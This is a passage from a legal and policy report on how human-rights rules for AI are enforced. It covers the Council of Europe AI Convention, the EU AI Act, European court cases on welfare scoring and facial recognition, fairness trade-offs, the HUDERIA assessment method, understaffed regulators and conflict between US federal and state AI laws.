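This did not prevent the Omnibus, because the Convention is not in force. Until it is, the EU only has to avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, and postponing a law without repealing it hardly does that. EU judges have gone further once, in *Opel Austria* (1997). The Council had imposed a duty on Austrian gearboxes less than two weeks before a free trade agreement that forbade such duties took effect. The EU's lower court annulled the duty, holding that traders could rely on an agreement the EU had already approved. But the court limited this protection to agreements with a known starting date and provisions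 that would have direct effect. The AI Convention has no starting date, and few if any of its provisions are likely to have direct effect.

Entry into force would strengthen the argument only slightly, because the phrase "adopt or maintain" does not forbid a Party to replace a strong measure with a weaker one that is still adequate. The Commission itself described the Convention as a "common minimum standard". Where EU law exceeds that minimum, the EU can lower its requirements to that level. The minimum is low for staff knowledge, the subject of the new rule, since Article 20 of the Convention only requires Parties to "encourage and promote" digital skills.

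The treaty would matter more if the EU fell below the minimum, which the delay could cause. If four more signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, the Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, eight months before the first high-risk rules. During those months the EU would have a duty to the other Parties to maintain measures that give people enough information to contest decisions an AI system "substantially informed". The GDPR covers only part of that duty. Many national laws on public administration would cover the rest, but the EU has said that it implements the treaty exclusively through EU law. The EU could reply that the Convention allows measures to vary with the risk and sets no separate deadline for them. That defence would be reasonable for a short delay but weak for a welfare system that may remain exempt until 2030.

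Even then, another Party could do little more than raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties. The EU's first report would be due within two years of the treaty taking effect, by which time the Annex III rules should apply to new systems. If lawmakers repealed the high-risk rules without replacing them, the other Parties would have a much stronger complaint.

### Who could act if a member state did not apply the rules?

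The Commission is the main enforcer against governments. If a member state failed to set up a regulator or ignored the AI Act in its own welfare offices, the Commission could send it a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, and finally take it to the Court of Justice under Article 258 TFEU. If the state disobeyed the judgment, the Court could fine it. Another member state could bring the case instead, but governments rarely sue each other.

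Once the Convention is in force, the Commission could also rely on the treaty itself. It relied on another treaty in a case about the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille into which a French power station was releasing large amounts of fresh water. France and the EU had both joined that treaty, which required "all appropriate measures" against pollution of the Mediterranean. In 2004 the Court held that France had breached it. The AI Convention's wording is about as loose, so the Commission can still bring such a case when the duties are vague. In most AI cases, though, the Commission would find it easier to prove a breach of the AI Act, which has more detailed rules.

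The Court of Justice held in *Star Fruit* (1989) that the Commission may decide whether to sue a member state, and that a private complainant cannot challenge its refusal. The woman would therefore do better in a national court. That court must apply the AI Act once the Act's rules cover her case, and it can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret them. She could also claim damages from the state if its breach of EU law was serious enough and caused her loss.

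Governments outside the EU could not bring a complaint under the Convention against France or Germany, because neither will be a Party. If France failed to meet the Convention's requirements, Norway, for instance, would have to raise the matter with the EU.

That would change if the member states later joined alongside the EU, a fallback the Council has kept open. Article 27(2) of the Convention would then govern relations among them. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the article provides that Parties that belong to the EU "shall, in their mutual relations, apply European Union rules" on matters the treaty covers. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause. If Germany thought that France was neglecting AI oversight, it would have to rely on the AI Act and the EU's own courts. EU law already limits member states' use of outside tribunals against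 each other. In 2006 the Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the United Kingdom, then a member state, to an international tribunal over a nuclear plant at Sellafield.

The clause has two limits. EU rules apply "without prejudice to the object and purpose" of the Convention, so member states could not agree among themselves on rules that defeat it. They would also have to apply the Convention in full in their relations with Parties outside the EU, so if France breached the Convention, Norway could raise the breach with France directly. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein would also come under the clause to the extent that they adopt the AI Act through the European Economic Area.

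## Can existing human rights treaties be enforced against AI systems?

Courts have already enforced the European Convention on Human Rights against governments that use AI or similar software, mostly in privacy cases. The Convention dates from 1950 and binds every member of the Council of Europe. Article 8 protects private life. Once a claimant shows that a public authority has interfered with hers, the government must show that the interference was in accordance with the law, served a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and was "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition includes proportionality, meaning that the aim must justify the intrusion.

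### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) was much like the fraud scoring in the welfare example. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to link their records on people's work, taxes, property, housing and benefits. The software gave points for each warning sign and flagged anyone whose score passed a threshold. Analysts checked the matches, and the minister sent the public bodies "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating. Nobody had to tell those people about the reports. The government kept the model secret and used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

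Several civil society groups sued the State, and a trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8, which Dutch judges can apply directly under their constitution.

The judges accepted much of the government's case, including the pressing need to fight fraud that was costing the country hundreds of millions of euros a year. The legislation failed because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The judges could not see the warning signs or how officials had validated them. A person therefore had no real way to contest a risk report, and the court could not tell whether the system singled out poor or immigrant families. No independent body reviewed a project before it began, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not use.

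The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the claimants and the people they represented. It refused to order the State to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. It also rejected the claims of two writers as inadmissible because they had not shown that SyRI was likely to have used their data.

The government did not appeal, and the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. But the junior minister responsible said she would keep exploring risk models. The government soon proposed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which the claimants nicknamed "Super SyRI" in Privacy First's *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet*. Parliament passed it in 2024.

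### Facial recognition in South Wales

Later in 2020, the Court of Appeal in London ruled on live facial recognition. South Wales Police had used cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued under Article 8, which British claimants can use through the Human Rights Act. He lost in 2019 but won most of his appeal in August 2020.

The High Court summarised that ruling in a later case about London, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). The Court of Appeal had found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could cover almost anyone. The interference was therefore not in accordance with the law.

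Bridges lost on proportionality. The system almost immediately deleted the data of anyone it did not match, so the judges considered the effect on him negligible. They added that scanning many other people as well did not give this effect more weight.

He also won on a point of purely domestic law. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups, and the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully. South Wales Police did not appeal. It revised its policy and later resumed using the cameras.

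### A protester on the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found photographs of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. According to Glukhin, the officers told him that facial recognition cameras had found him. A court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

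In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Glukhin. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, and the government neither denied using it nor offered another explanation of how they had identified him, so the judges accepted that the police had used it. They had "strong doubts" that Russian law was clear enough, since it allowed the police to process biometric data in connection with any court proceedings. But they decided the case on whether using facial recognition was necessary. They found that the technology was highly intrusive and that its live use required the highest level of justification. One man's peaceful protest, which was not a crime under Russian law, did not come close to justifying it.

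The Court found violations of Article 8 and of Article 10, on freedom of expression, and awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. He has probably received neither sum. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention in September 2022, and a Russian law of that year bars the authorities from carrying out the Court's judgments that became final after 15 March 2022.

The ruling did not ban facial recognition, and the judges expressly declined to decide whether police use of it can be justified in general. Cocito (2024) concludes in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the Court considered the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. A government with clear rules and a serious crime to investigate would have a much better case than Russia had.

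### The London police win in 2026

In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer youth worker, to a watchlist entry for his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. In May he and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. The police, who had already decided to review their policy, issued a new one in September and paid Thompson to settle his claim about the old one. He and Carlo then challenged the new policy under Articles 8 and 10, and under Article 11 on freedom of assembly.

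The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The new policy allows live facial recognition in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. To find crime hotspots, analysts divide London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for its police district. The policy also lists who can be on a watchlist and requires an officer to judge that each deployment is proportionate.

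The judges held that these rules together were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants' expert had calculated that cameras would be allowed in 85% of London on the basis of crime hotspots, or 62% on a second calculation. The judges found the figures unhelpful because a power can be broad without being arbitrary.

The case left the most important objections undecided. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the Equality Act, and the judges said the claimants' barrister had only "faintly asserted" a risk of race discrimination. The judges also refused to consider what permanent cameras might lead to, because they considered it speculation. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also stresses how much the challenge left unanswered because it was framed so narrowly.

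The European Court of Human Rights might have been less accommodating than the High Court. In *Glukhin* it called live facial recognition particularly intrusive, whereas the High Court followed the *Bridges* ruling and ranked it as more intrusive than ordinary photographs but less intrusive than storing DNA. The claimants plan to appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

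Meanwhile the police have expanded their use of the technology. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that they plan to put cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a six-month pilot in Croydon. In Croydon more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. In November a hundred officers began testing handheld devices that scan faces on the street, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

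### What did the courts find lacking?

| | SyRI | *Bridges* | *Glukhin* | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the rules clear enough? | Not decided | No | Strong doubts | Yes |
| Could people see how the authorities used the system? | No, and this was the main failing | Not the main issue | No record or notice required | Yes; the police had published the policy |
| Was the interference proportionate? | No | Yes | No | Not argued |
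| Had anyone checked for bias? | The court could not tell | No | Not considered | Barely argued |
| Who won? | Claimants | Claimant, on most points | Claimant | Police |

A claim that the rules are unclear is often the easiest to win, but a government can answer it by writing better rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's policy did not settle who could be put on a watchlist or where facial recognition cameras could be used. By 2024 the Metropolitan Police had a policy that specified both in detail. This is a gain because officers now have to follow published limits, but the public sees more cameras than before the litigation began. A ruling that the use itself is disproportionate, like the one in *Glukhin*, is harder to avoid by rewriting the rules.

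A general right to privacy was enough in these cases because AI systems used by the police and welfare offices process personal data. The claimants only had to show that the state had processed such data in a way that affected private life, and the state then had to justify doing so. They did not have to prove that the software was AI. The Dutch government described SyRI as a simple decision tree, and the judges found no sign that it used deep learning. Under the AI Convention, the government could have disputed whether SyRI met the definition of an AI system, but that question did not affect the outcome under Article 8.

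The Hague District Court used the more detailed principles behind EU data protection law to interpret the general right in Article 8. These principles include transparency and the rule that officials should collect no more data than they need. Without them, the phrase "necessary in a democratic society" would have given the judges much less guidance.

Article 8 is less useful when the harm has little to do with private life. The woman who was denied a welfare benefit could use it to challenge secret scoring, but it would not normally entitle her to the benefit.

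### How can a claimant reach a private company?

Only states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so nobody can sue a company at the European Court of Human Rights. A claimant has to argue that the state failed in its duty to protect her from the company. Lawyers call this duty a positive obligation.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer had monitored an engineer's online messages and dismissed him for using the company's internet connection for personal purposes. He sued the company in Romania and lost. The Strasbourg court then held, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had violated Article 8. The Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him how far the monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. An employee whose company uses AI to read her messages or score her work could make the same argument in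 Strasbourg, but she would have to sue in her own country first.

A claimant could easily lose. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), supermarket cashiers complained that their employer had filmed them with hidden cameras. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because the Spanish judges had properly weighed the cashiers' privacy against the employer's well-founded suspicion of theft. States can choose among many ways of protecting people from one another, so the Court mostly asks whether the national system took the claimant's rights seriously.

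Positive obligations could also apply to the severe risks that governments discussed at the AI summits. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life, which requires states to regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private. A claimant could argue that developing some advanced AI models is a dangerous activity. She would also have to show that the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real risk to life, which is much easier to show after a disaster.

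### Which states lack this route?

These claims depend on an international court that individuals can use, or on national judges who apply the same treaty. The Americas and Africa also have regional human rights courts, although most African states do not let individuals bring cases directly. Asia has no such court. Among the AI Convention's signatories outside Europe, Uruguay accepts the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States are not subject to any regional human rights court.

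Most states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty whose Article 17 also protects privacy. A Canadian can complain of a violation to the UN Human Rights Committee, but its conclusions are not binding judgments. Israel, Japan and the United States do not accept such complaints, and China has never ratified the treaty. People in these countries must rely mainly on their own constitutions and statutes.

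### How did non-binding climate targets gain force in *Urgenda*?

Non-binding texts can acquire legal effect if a court uses them to decide what a binding treaty requires. The Dutch Supreme Court did this in *Urgenda* in December 2019, when it ordered the State to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, relied on the rights to life and private life in Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Dutch judges held that these rights oblige the State to protect its residents from dangerous climate change. But neither article mentions emissions, so the judges needed another source to decide how much the State had to cut them.

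They found it in texts that did not bind the Netherlands. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had reported that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C. Governments then cited that range in decisions at several annual climate conferences. The Dutch government had aimed for a 30% cut until 2011, when it lowered its target.

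The judges used the conference decisions to interpret the European Convention, without treating them as binding. They followed *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), in which the Strasbourg court said it could interpret the Convention using standards that states widely share, even if the state in question had not accepted them. The scientific report and the repeated decisions showed a broad consensus that developed countries had to cut emissions by at least 25%. The State could have made a smaller cut if it had explained why that was responsible, but the judges found it had not. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

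A similar claim based on the AI summit declarations would be much weaker, because they contain no figure or other standard that a judge could apply. Detailed technical guidance would be a better basis. In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights referred to a Council of Europe committee's non-binding 2021 guidelines on facial recognition when it described live facial recognition as particularly intrusive. The guidelines call for clear criteria for watchlists and proof that each deployment is strictly necessary.

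A later Dutch case shows that a general duty can be hard to enforce without a precise standard. In November 2024 an appeal court in The Hague accepted that the oil company Shell had a duty under Dutch law to limit its emissions. The court drew on human rights and non-binding guidelines for business. But it overturned an order to cut emissions by 45%, because it found no scientific consensus on a percentage for an individual company. The environmental group that brought the case appealed to the Supreme Court. An AI developer facing a similar claim could argue that experts have not agreed on how much risk a model should be allowed to pose.

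### Could the AI Convention guide human rights courts?

Jacques Ziller, a scholar of European law, shares Stoyanova's view that human rights courts may use the AI Convention to interpret older treaties. This is a prediction, but it is consistent with the practice of the European Court of Human Rights. Under *Demir and Baykara*, the Court could consult the AI Convention even before it enters into force, and in a case against a state that never ratified it.

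In the welfare case, for example, the woman could argue that Article 8 of the European Convention entitles her to an explanation of her score, although the Convention does not set out such a right. She could cite Article 14 of the AI Convention as evidence that European states now expect people to receive enough information to contest a decision that AI "substantially informed". If the Strasbourg court agreed, the AI Convention would affect a binding judgment without having direct effect in any country.

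A court that relies on shared standards has to find that states share them, but only the European Union has ratified the AI Convention. The signatures of 20 states and the EU's decision to join on behalf of its members are some evidence of agreement, though neither is as strong as wide ratification would be.

A government could also use the AI Convention against a claimant. The negotiators removed a right to human review from the early drafts, and a government could cite this as proof that European states did not agree on one. The claimant could reply that Article 21 preserves her existing rights, but the article would not oblige the court to extend Article 8 to a right the negotiators had considered and left out.

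## What hinders human-rights-based AI rules inside states?

After a state accepts human rights rules for AI, officials must turn them into tests, regulators need staff to apply them, and the people affected must prove a violation. Divided powers, security exemptions and changes of government can also weaken the rules.

### Turning a right into a test

It is harder to test whether an AI system discriminates than whether it answers within a second, because discrimination has several reasonable definitions. These definitions can conflict, for example when a welfare office uses a system to flag possible fraud among two groups of claimants.

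| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims the system flags | 80 | 160 |
| Honest claims the system flags | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 8.9% | 20% |

A fraud-detection system's flags can be equally reliable for two groups, and the system can catch 80% of the fraud in each. It can still flag honest people in group B more than twice as often as those in group A. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that an imperfect system cannot equalise all three of these measures when the groups' underlying rates differ. Someone has to decide which measure matters most, and neither the AI Convention nor the EU's AI Act does.

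HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary assessment method, gives officials a procedure for such decisions. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides it into four elements, which users may reorder or use in part. A welfare office that followed all four would work like this:

1. It analyses the context. Staff describe the system's purpose, its data and the people it could affect. They list risk factors in the field of use, the design and the deployment, such as a history of bias in the benefits system, and map the rights at stake. Then they sort the system by risk, so that a harmless one needs no further work. They also answer the "zero questions", which include whether an existing process would do the job better and whether the data are good enough.
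2. It consults the people affected. Staff identify the groups most at risk, consider what their own backgrounds might lead them to overlook, set aims for the consultation, choose a method and carry it out.
3. It assesses each possible harm by its seriousness, the number of people affected and for how long, how far the harm can be reversed, and how probable it is. The office can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it may not be able to undo an eviction that followed.
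4. It plans a response. The best option is to avoid the harm, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, compensating them. The plan should also cover remedies where appropriate.

The office then repeats the review throughout the system's life, because new data, a redesign or a change in the law can alter the risks.

HUDERIA has no pass mark and no fixed formula for combining the four measures of harm. A team can use a calculation, a matrix or its own judgement, so two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same system. The Council of Europe also states that the guidance sets no minimum standards and is not "a means for implementing" the AI Convention. Some supporting material, including guidance on roles and on whom to consult, was still unwritten in April 2026.

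Ukraine ran a pilot in 2024 and 2025. Leslie and Klymchuk report in *From Treaty to Practice* that the digital ministry gave each participating company a mentor with legal expertise. The products included video analytics, a fitness app, a tool that fills in doctors' reports and a platform for analysing open-source intelligence. Participants asked for basic human rights training, more examples of how to rate the severity of a harm, and a way to check compliance with the AI Act at the same time. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services in its AI sandbox.

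This is evidence that companies can complete the process with help, but only weak evidence that it protects anyone. Klymchuk advises the ministry that ran the pilot, and Leslie works at a university that helped develop the method. They describe participants' feedback but no case in which a company changed or dropped a product. A follow-up project with Moldova will produce simpler tools, document templates and a prototype for AI-assisted evaluation, according to the Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups*.

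The rules could add fixed measures for common uses, such as a maximum gap between groups in the share of honest claimants a system flags. A regulator can enforce a minimum standard like this much more easily than it can penalise a company for a careless assessment. But developers might aim for the number and ignore harms it does not capture, so a fixed measure would work best as a minimum, with the wider assessment still required.

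### Authorities without enough staff or power

The AI Act gave EU member states until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify some high-risk systems. A week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities, according to Pinto's *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). Shortly after the deadline, only seven had appointed a market surveillance authority, according to ECO's *Portugal is not alone*.

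Progress since then has been slow. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, reported for the European Parliament's research service that the European Commission's list of national contact points covered eight states by March 2026. In June the Future of Life Institute counted nine states with both authorities, 12 with partial arrangements and six with neither. The count of nine may be too high. It includes Denmark, based on a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor.

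The authority a state names to enforce AI rules may not be independent. The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to work independently and impartially, but Hungary gave this role to its minister for enterprise development.

States also had to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, by 2 November 2024. Six months after the deadline, 25 states had named 210 bodies, according to the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025). All 27 had named theirs by June 2026. Listing these bodies was easier because most already existed, and governments could list them without giving them any money.

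Many of these bodies were short of money before they took on AI. *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes a persistent pattern in which governments expand a body's tasks without a matching increase in resources. Belgium's federal government agreed in 2025 to cut the equality body Unia's budget by 25%. Before taking on the AI role, Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) warned in its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules* that it would need adequate money, technology and staff.

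Data protection authorities have similar problems. In a 2024 study, FRA found that underfunding and understaffing kept them from fully carrying out their mandates. Officials felt unprepared to regulate AI, lacked time to research it and could not afford specialists, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Many prioritized complaints, which left less time for other work. This approach suits AI poorly because people who don't know that a system scored them will not complain.

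The shortage also affects the European Commission. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained new powers over the most capable models in August 2026. Two months later, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

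Outside the EU, the problem is often a lack of legal power. Schwab and colleagues found that governments in the 20 jurisdictions they studied had set up almost all the bodies that evaluate AI models without giving them power to act on their findings. Okolo and Raji (2026) note in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Kenya's robotics and AI bill has drawn criticism for lacking effective enforcement.

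One remedy is to share expertise. The AI Act provides for a panel of up to 60 independent scientists whom national authorities can consult, and the Council of Europe has run a project to train equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal to detect discrimination by AI. But training cannot make up for a budget cut, as Belgium's experience shows. Finance ministries could reasonably object that they cannot fund a specialist team in every rights body, since Belgium alone has listed 20. A small shared technical team would cost less, but it would need to be independent of the ministries whose systems it examined.

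### How can people prove what a system did?

The equality committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". A rejected applicant may see only a standard letter. In the Dutch SyRI case, no one was required to tell people that the system had flagged them, and even the judges could not see how it worked.

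Companies may also refuse to disclose how a system works because it is a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose developer would not reveal how it weighted different factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the score had not determined it. It required future reports with COMPAS scores to include a warning to judges about the program's limits, including the secrecy, but did not order the company to disclose its method.

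EU law is more favourable to claimants. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the refused phone contract, the Court of Justice also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Under EU discrimination law, once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or public body has to disprove it. The claimant still has to obtain those facts, and in *Meister* (2012) the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the company had hired, though a judge could count the company's silence against it.

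The European Commission proposed a stronger remedy, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Industry groups objected that it would add more rules on top of the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

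Public registers of algorithms are a more modest remedy. The Dutch government opened one in December 2022, but publication was voluntary for most systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which 5% were in the register.

A duty to publish does not solve the problem by itself. The British government made its register mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that it contained only 33 records by January 2025. Neither government penalised departments for leaving systems out.

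Officials object that detailed entries could help fraudsters evade detection. That may justify withholding the exact warning signs a system uses, but it hardly justifies withholding the system's existence, purpose and supplier. A register also cannot show a claimant that a system scored her in particular. She needs a notice with the decision for that, so the duty to inform her under Article 14 of the AI Convention would help her more than any register. The register would probably be more useful to journalists and equality bodies, who look for patterns across many cases.

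Rights bodies have better access to information than the public. They can obtain records under the AI Act and, if those are not enough, ask for technical tests, according to the European Commission's *Article 77*. But they must keep what they learn confidential, so a body that finds evidence of bias may be unable to give it to someone who needs it in court.

### The conflict between Washington and the states

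In a federal country, the government that signs a treaty may lack control over the laws that carry it out. The AI Convention allows for this with its federal reservation. In the United States, the federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, while offering no general law of its own.

Legislators in 38 US states adopted about 100 measures on AI in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Some state laws protect rights directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions.

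In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress again for a law overriding many state rules.

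Only Congress, a federal agency acting within powers Congress gave it, or a court can override a state law, so a president cannot repeal one by executive order. But the threat of litigation can affect what states do, and Colorado is the clearest example. Its 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems used for decisions about jobs, housing and loans. The legislature had already postponed the law from February to June 2026 when the president's order singled it out for criticism. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In May the state replaced it with a narrower law that focuses on notices, explanations and human review, and takes effect in January 2027.

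Pressure from Washington was only partly responsible for that retreat. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had voiced doubts when he signed the original law, and local companies had lobbied against it for two years. Federal pressure has had less effect elsewhere. In early December 2026, California and New York still had their laws on frontier developers.

Companies want a single national standard and reasonably argue that 50 different definitions of a high-risk system would be expensive to follow. State officials object that Congress might abolish their rules and put little in their place. Congress could instead set a federal minimum that states may exceed, as in much of American civil rights law. This would address the states' objection, but companies could still face different rules in different states. A federal minimum would also leave the United States better able to carry out the AI Convention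 than a ban on state laws would, because a ban would remove protections that the country could otherwise report to other Parties.

### Police and security exemptions

Governments often write the widest exemptions for the agencies that can harm people most. Exemptions in domestic law can extend to ordinary policing, unlike those in the AI Convention.

A government can widen police use of facial recognition by statute, as Hungary did in March 2025. Its parliament banned assemblies that break the country's law against showing homosexuality to minors, a ban aimed at the Budapest Pride march. It also let police use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence, which now included attending a banned march. The AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes, and a judge or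 independent authority normally has to approve it first. Civil society groups argued that Hungary's law broke this rule. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police compare the images, because the Act does not ban searches made after the event in the same way.

The AI Act has its own exceptions for the police. Police and migration authorities will register most of their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. A person who suspects the police used such a system will therefore be unable to check.

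The usual remedy is inspection by independent people with security clearance. In Britain, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's decision to issue an interception warrant. Under the AI Act's weaker version, cleared staff of the market surveillance authority can examine the technical documents of high-risk systems that police forces build themselves. The police can fairly object to publishing the details of their methods, but not to confidential inspection. Campaigners object that inspectors who work in secret can't tell a victim what they found, and may grow too close to the agencies they supervise. Publishing yearly figures on how often each system was used and how many errors it made would meet part of that concern without exposing an investigation.

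### Changes of government and the race for investment

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act shows how quickly a national AI law can lose political support. The government introduced the bill in June 2022. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results from "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious violations.

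The bill lost allies because of its weaknesses. It left ministers to define a "high-impact system" later, and the official enforcing it would have worked within the ministry that promotes the AI industry. Civil society groups complained that the government had drafted it without proper public consultation, while businesses feared uncertain costs. The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. That June the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. A 2019 directive still requires federal departments to assess their own automated decisions, but it does not cover private companies.

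Competition for investment helps to explain why the government did not hurry to revive the bill, though the bill also failed for other reasons. Similar concerns led the EU to delay its high-risk rules. It is less certain that strict rules drive companies away. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and, at little extra cost, write fuller documentation only for markets that require it. If so, requiring documentation puts less investment at risk than ministers fear. But the argument doesn't cover rules that force a developer to change the model itself.

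The case against detailed rules is stronger for small firms. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A company without a quality management system would also have to create one. The study behind the Commission's proposal estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which could keep a start-up out of the market.

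Small firms also complain that the rules duplicate existing law. The participants in Ukraine, who wanted to check HUDERIA and the AI Act together, lend this complaint some support. A welfare office in the EU will need both a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment for the same scoring system. The AI Act limits the overlap by letting the office build the fundamental rights assessment on the data protection one, and it sets lower maximum fines for small companies. Lawmakers could reduce the burden further with free templates and shared testing. They have less reason to exempt small firms altogether, since a biased hiring tool does the same harm to an applicant whatever the size of the firm that built it.

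Repealing the new rules would also reopen gaps in existing law. Discrimination law forbids biased decisions, but it does not normally require a company to test its software beforehand or keep the records that would prove the bias.

A government can protect rules from being reversed after the next election by putting them in a statute instead of a policy, or by committing to them in a treaty. Opponents reply that voters should be free to change their minds, especially about a technology changing so fast. That is a good argument for reviewing technical requirements every few years, but a weaker one for removing a person's right to an explanation or an appeal.

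### Which obstacles could a treaty ease?

The table ranks the obstacles by how much the AI Convention could help with each once it is in force, from most to least.

| Rank | Obstacle | What the treaty could contribute | What only domestic politics can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turning rights into tests | Shared methods, worked examples and comparable reports | Which measure of fairness the law protects |
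| 2 | Proof | A duty to document systems and inform the people affected | Who bears the burden of proof, and penalties for secrecy |
| 3 | Weak authorities | A duty to give overseers powers, expertise and resources | The budget |
| 4 | Political reversal | A diplomatic cost for weakening the rules | Whether to stay in the treaty, which a Party can leave after about three months |
| 5 | Divided powers | A duty to encourage regions to act | Who may legislate on AI |
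| 6 | Security and policing | Coverage of ordinary policing | What counts as national security, and who inspects it |

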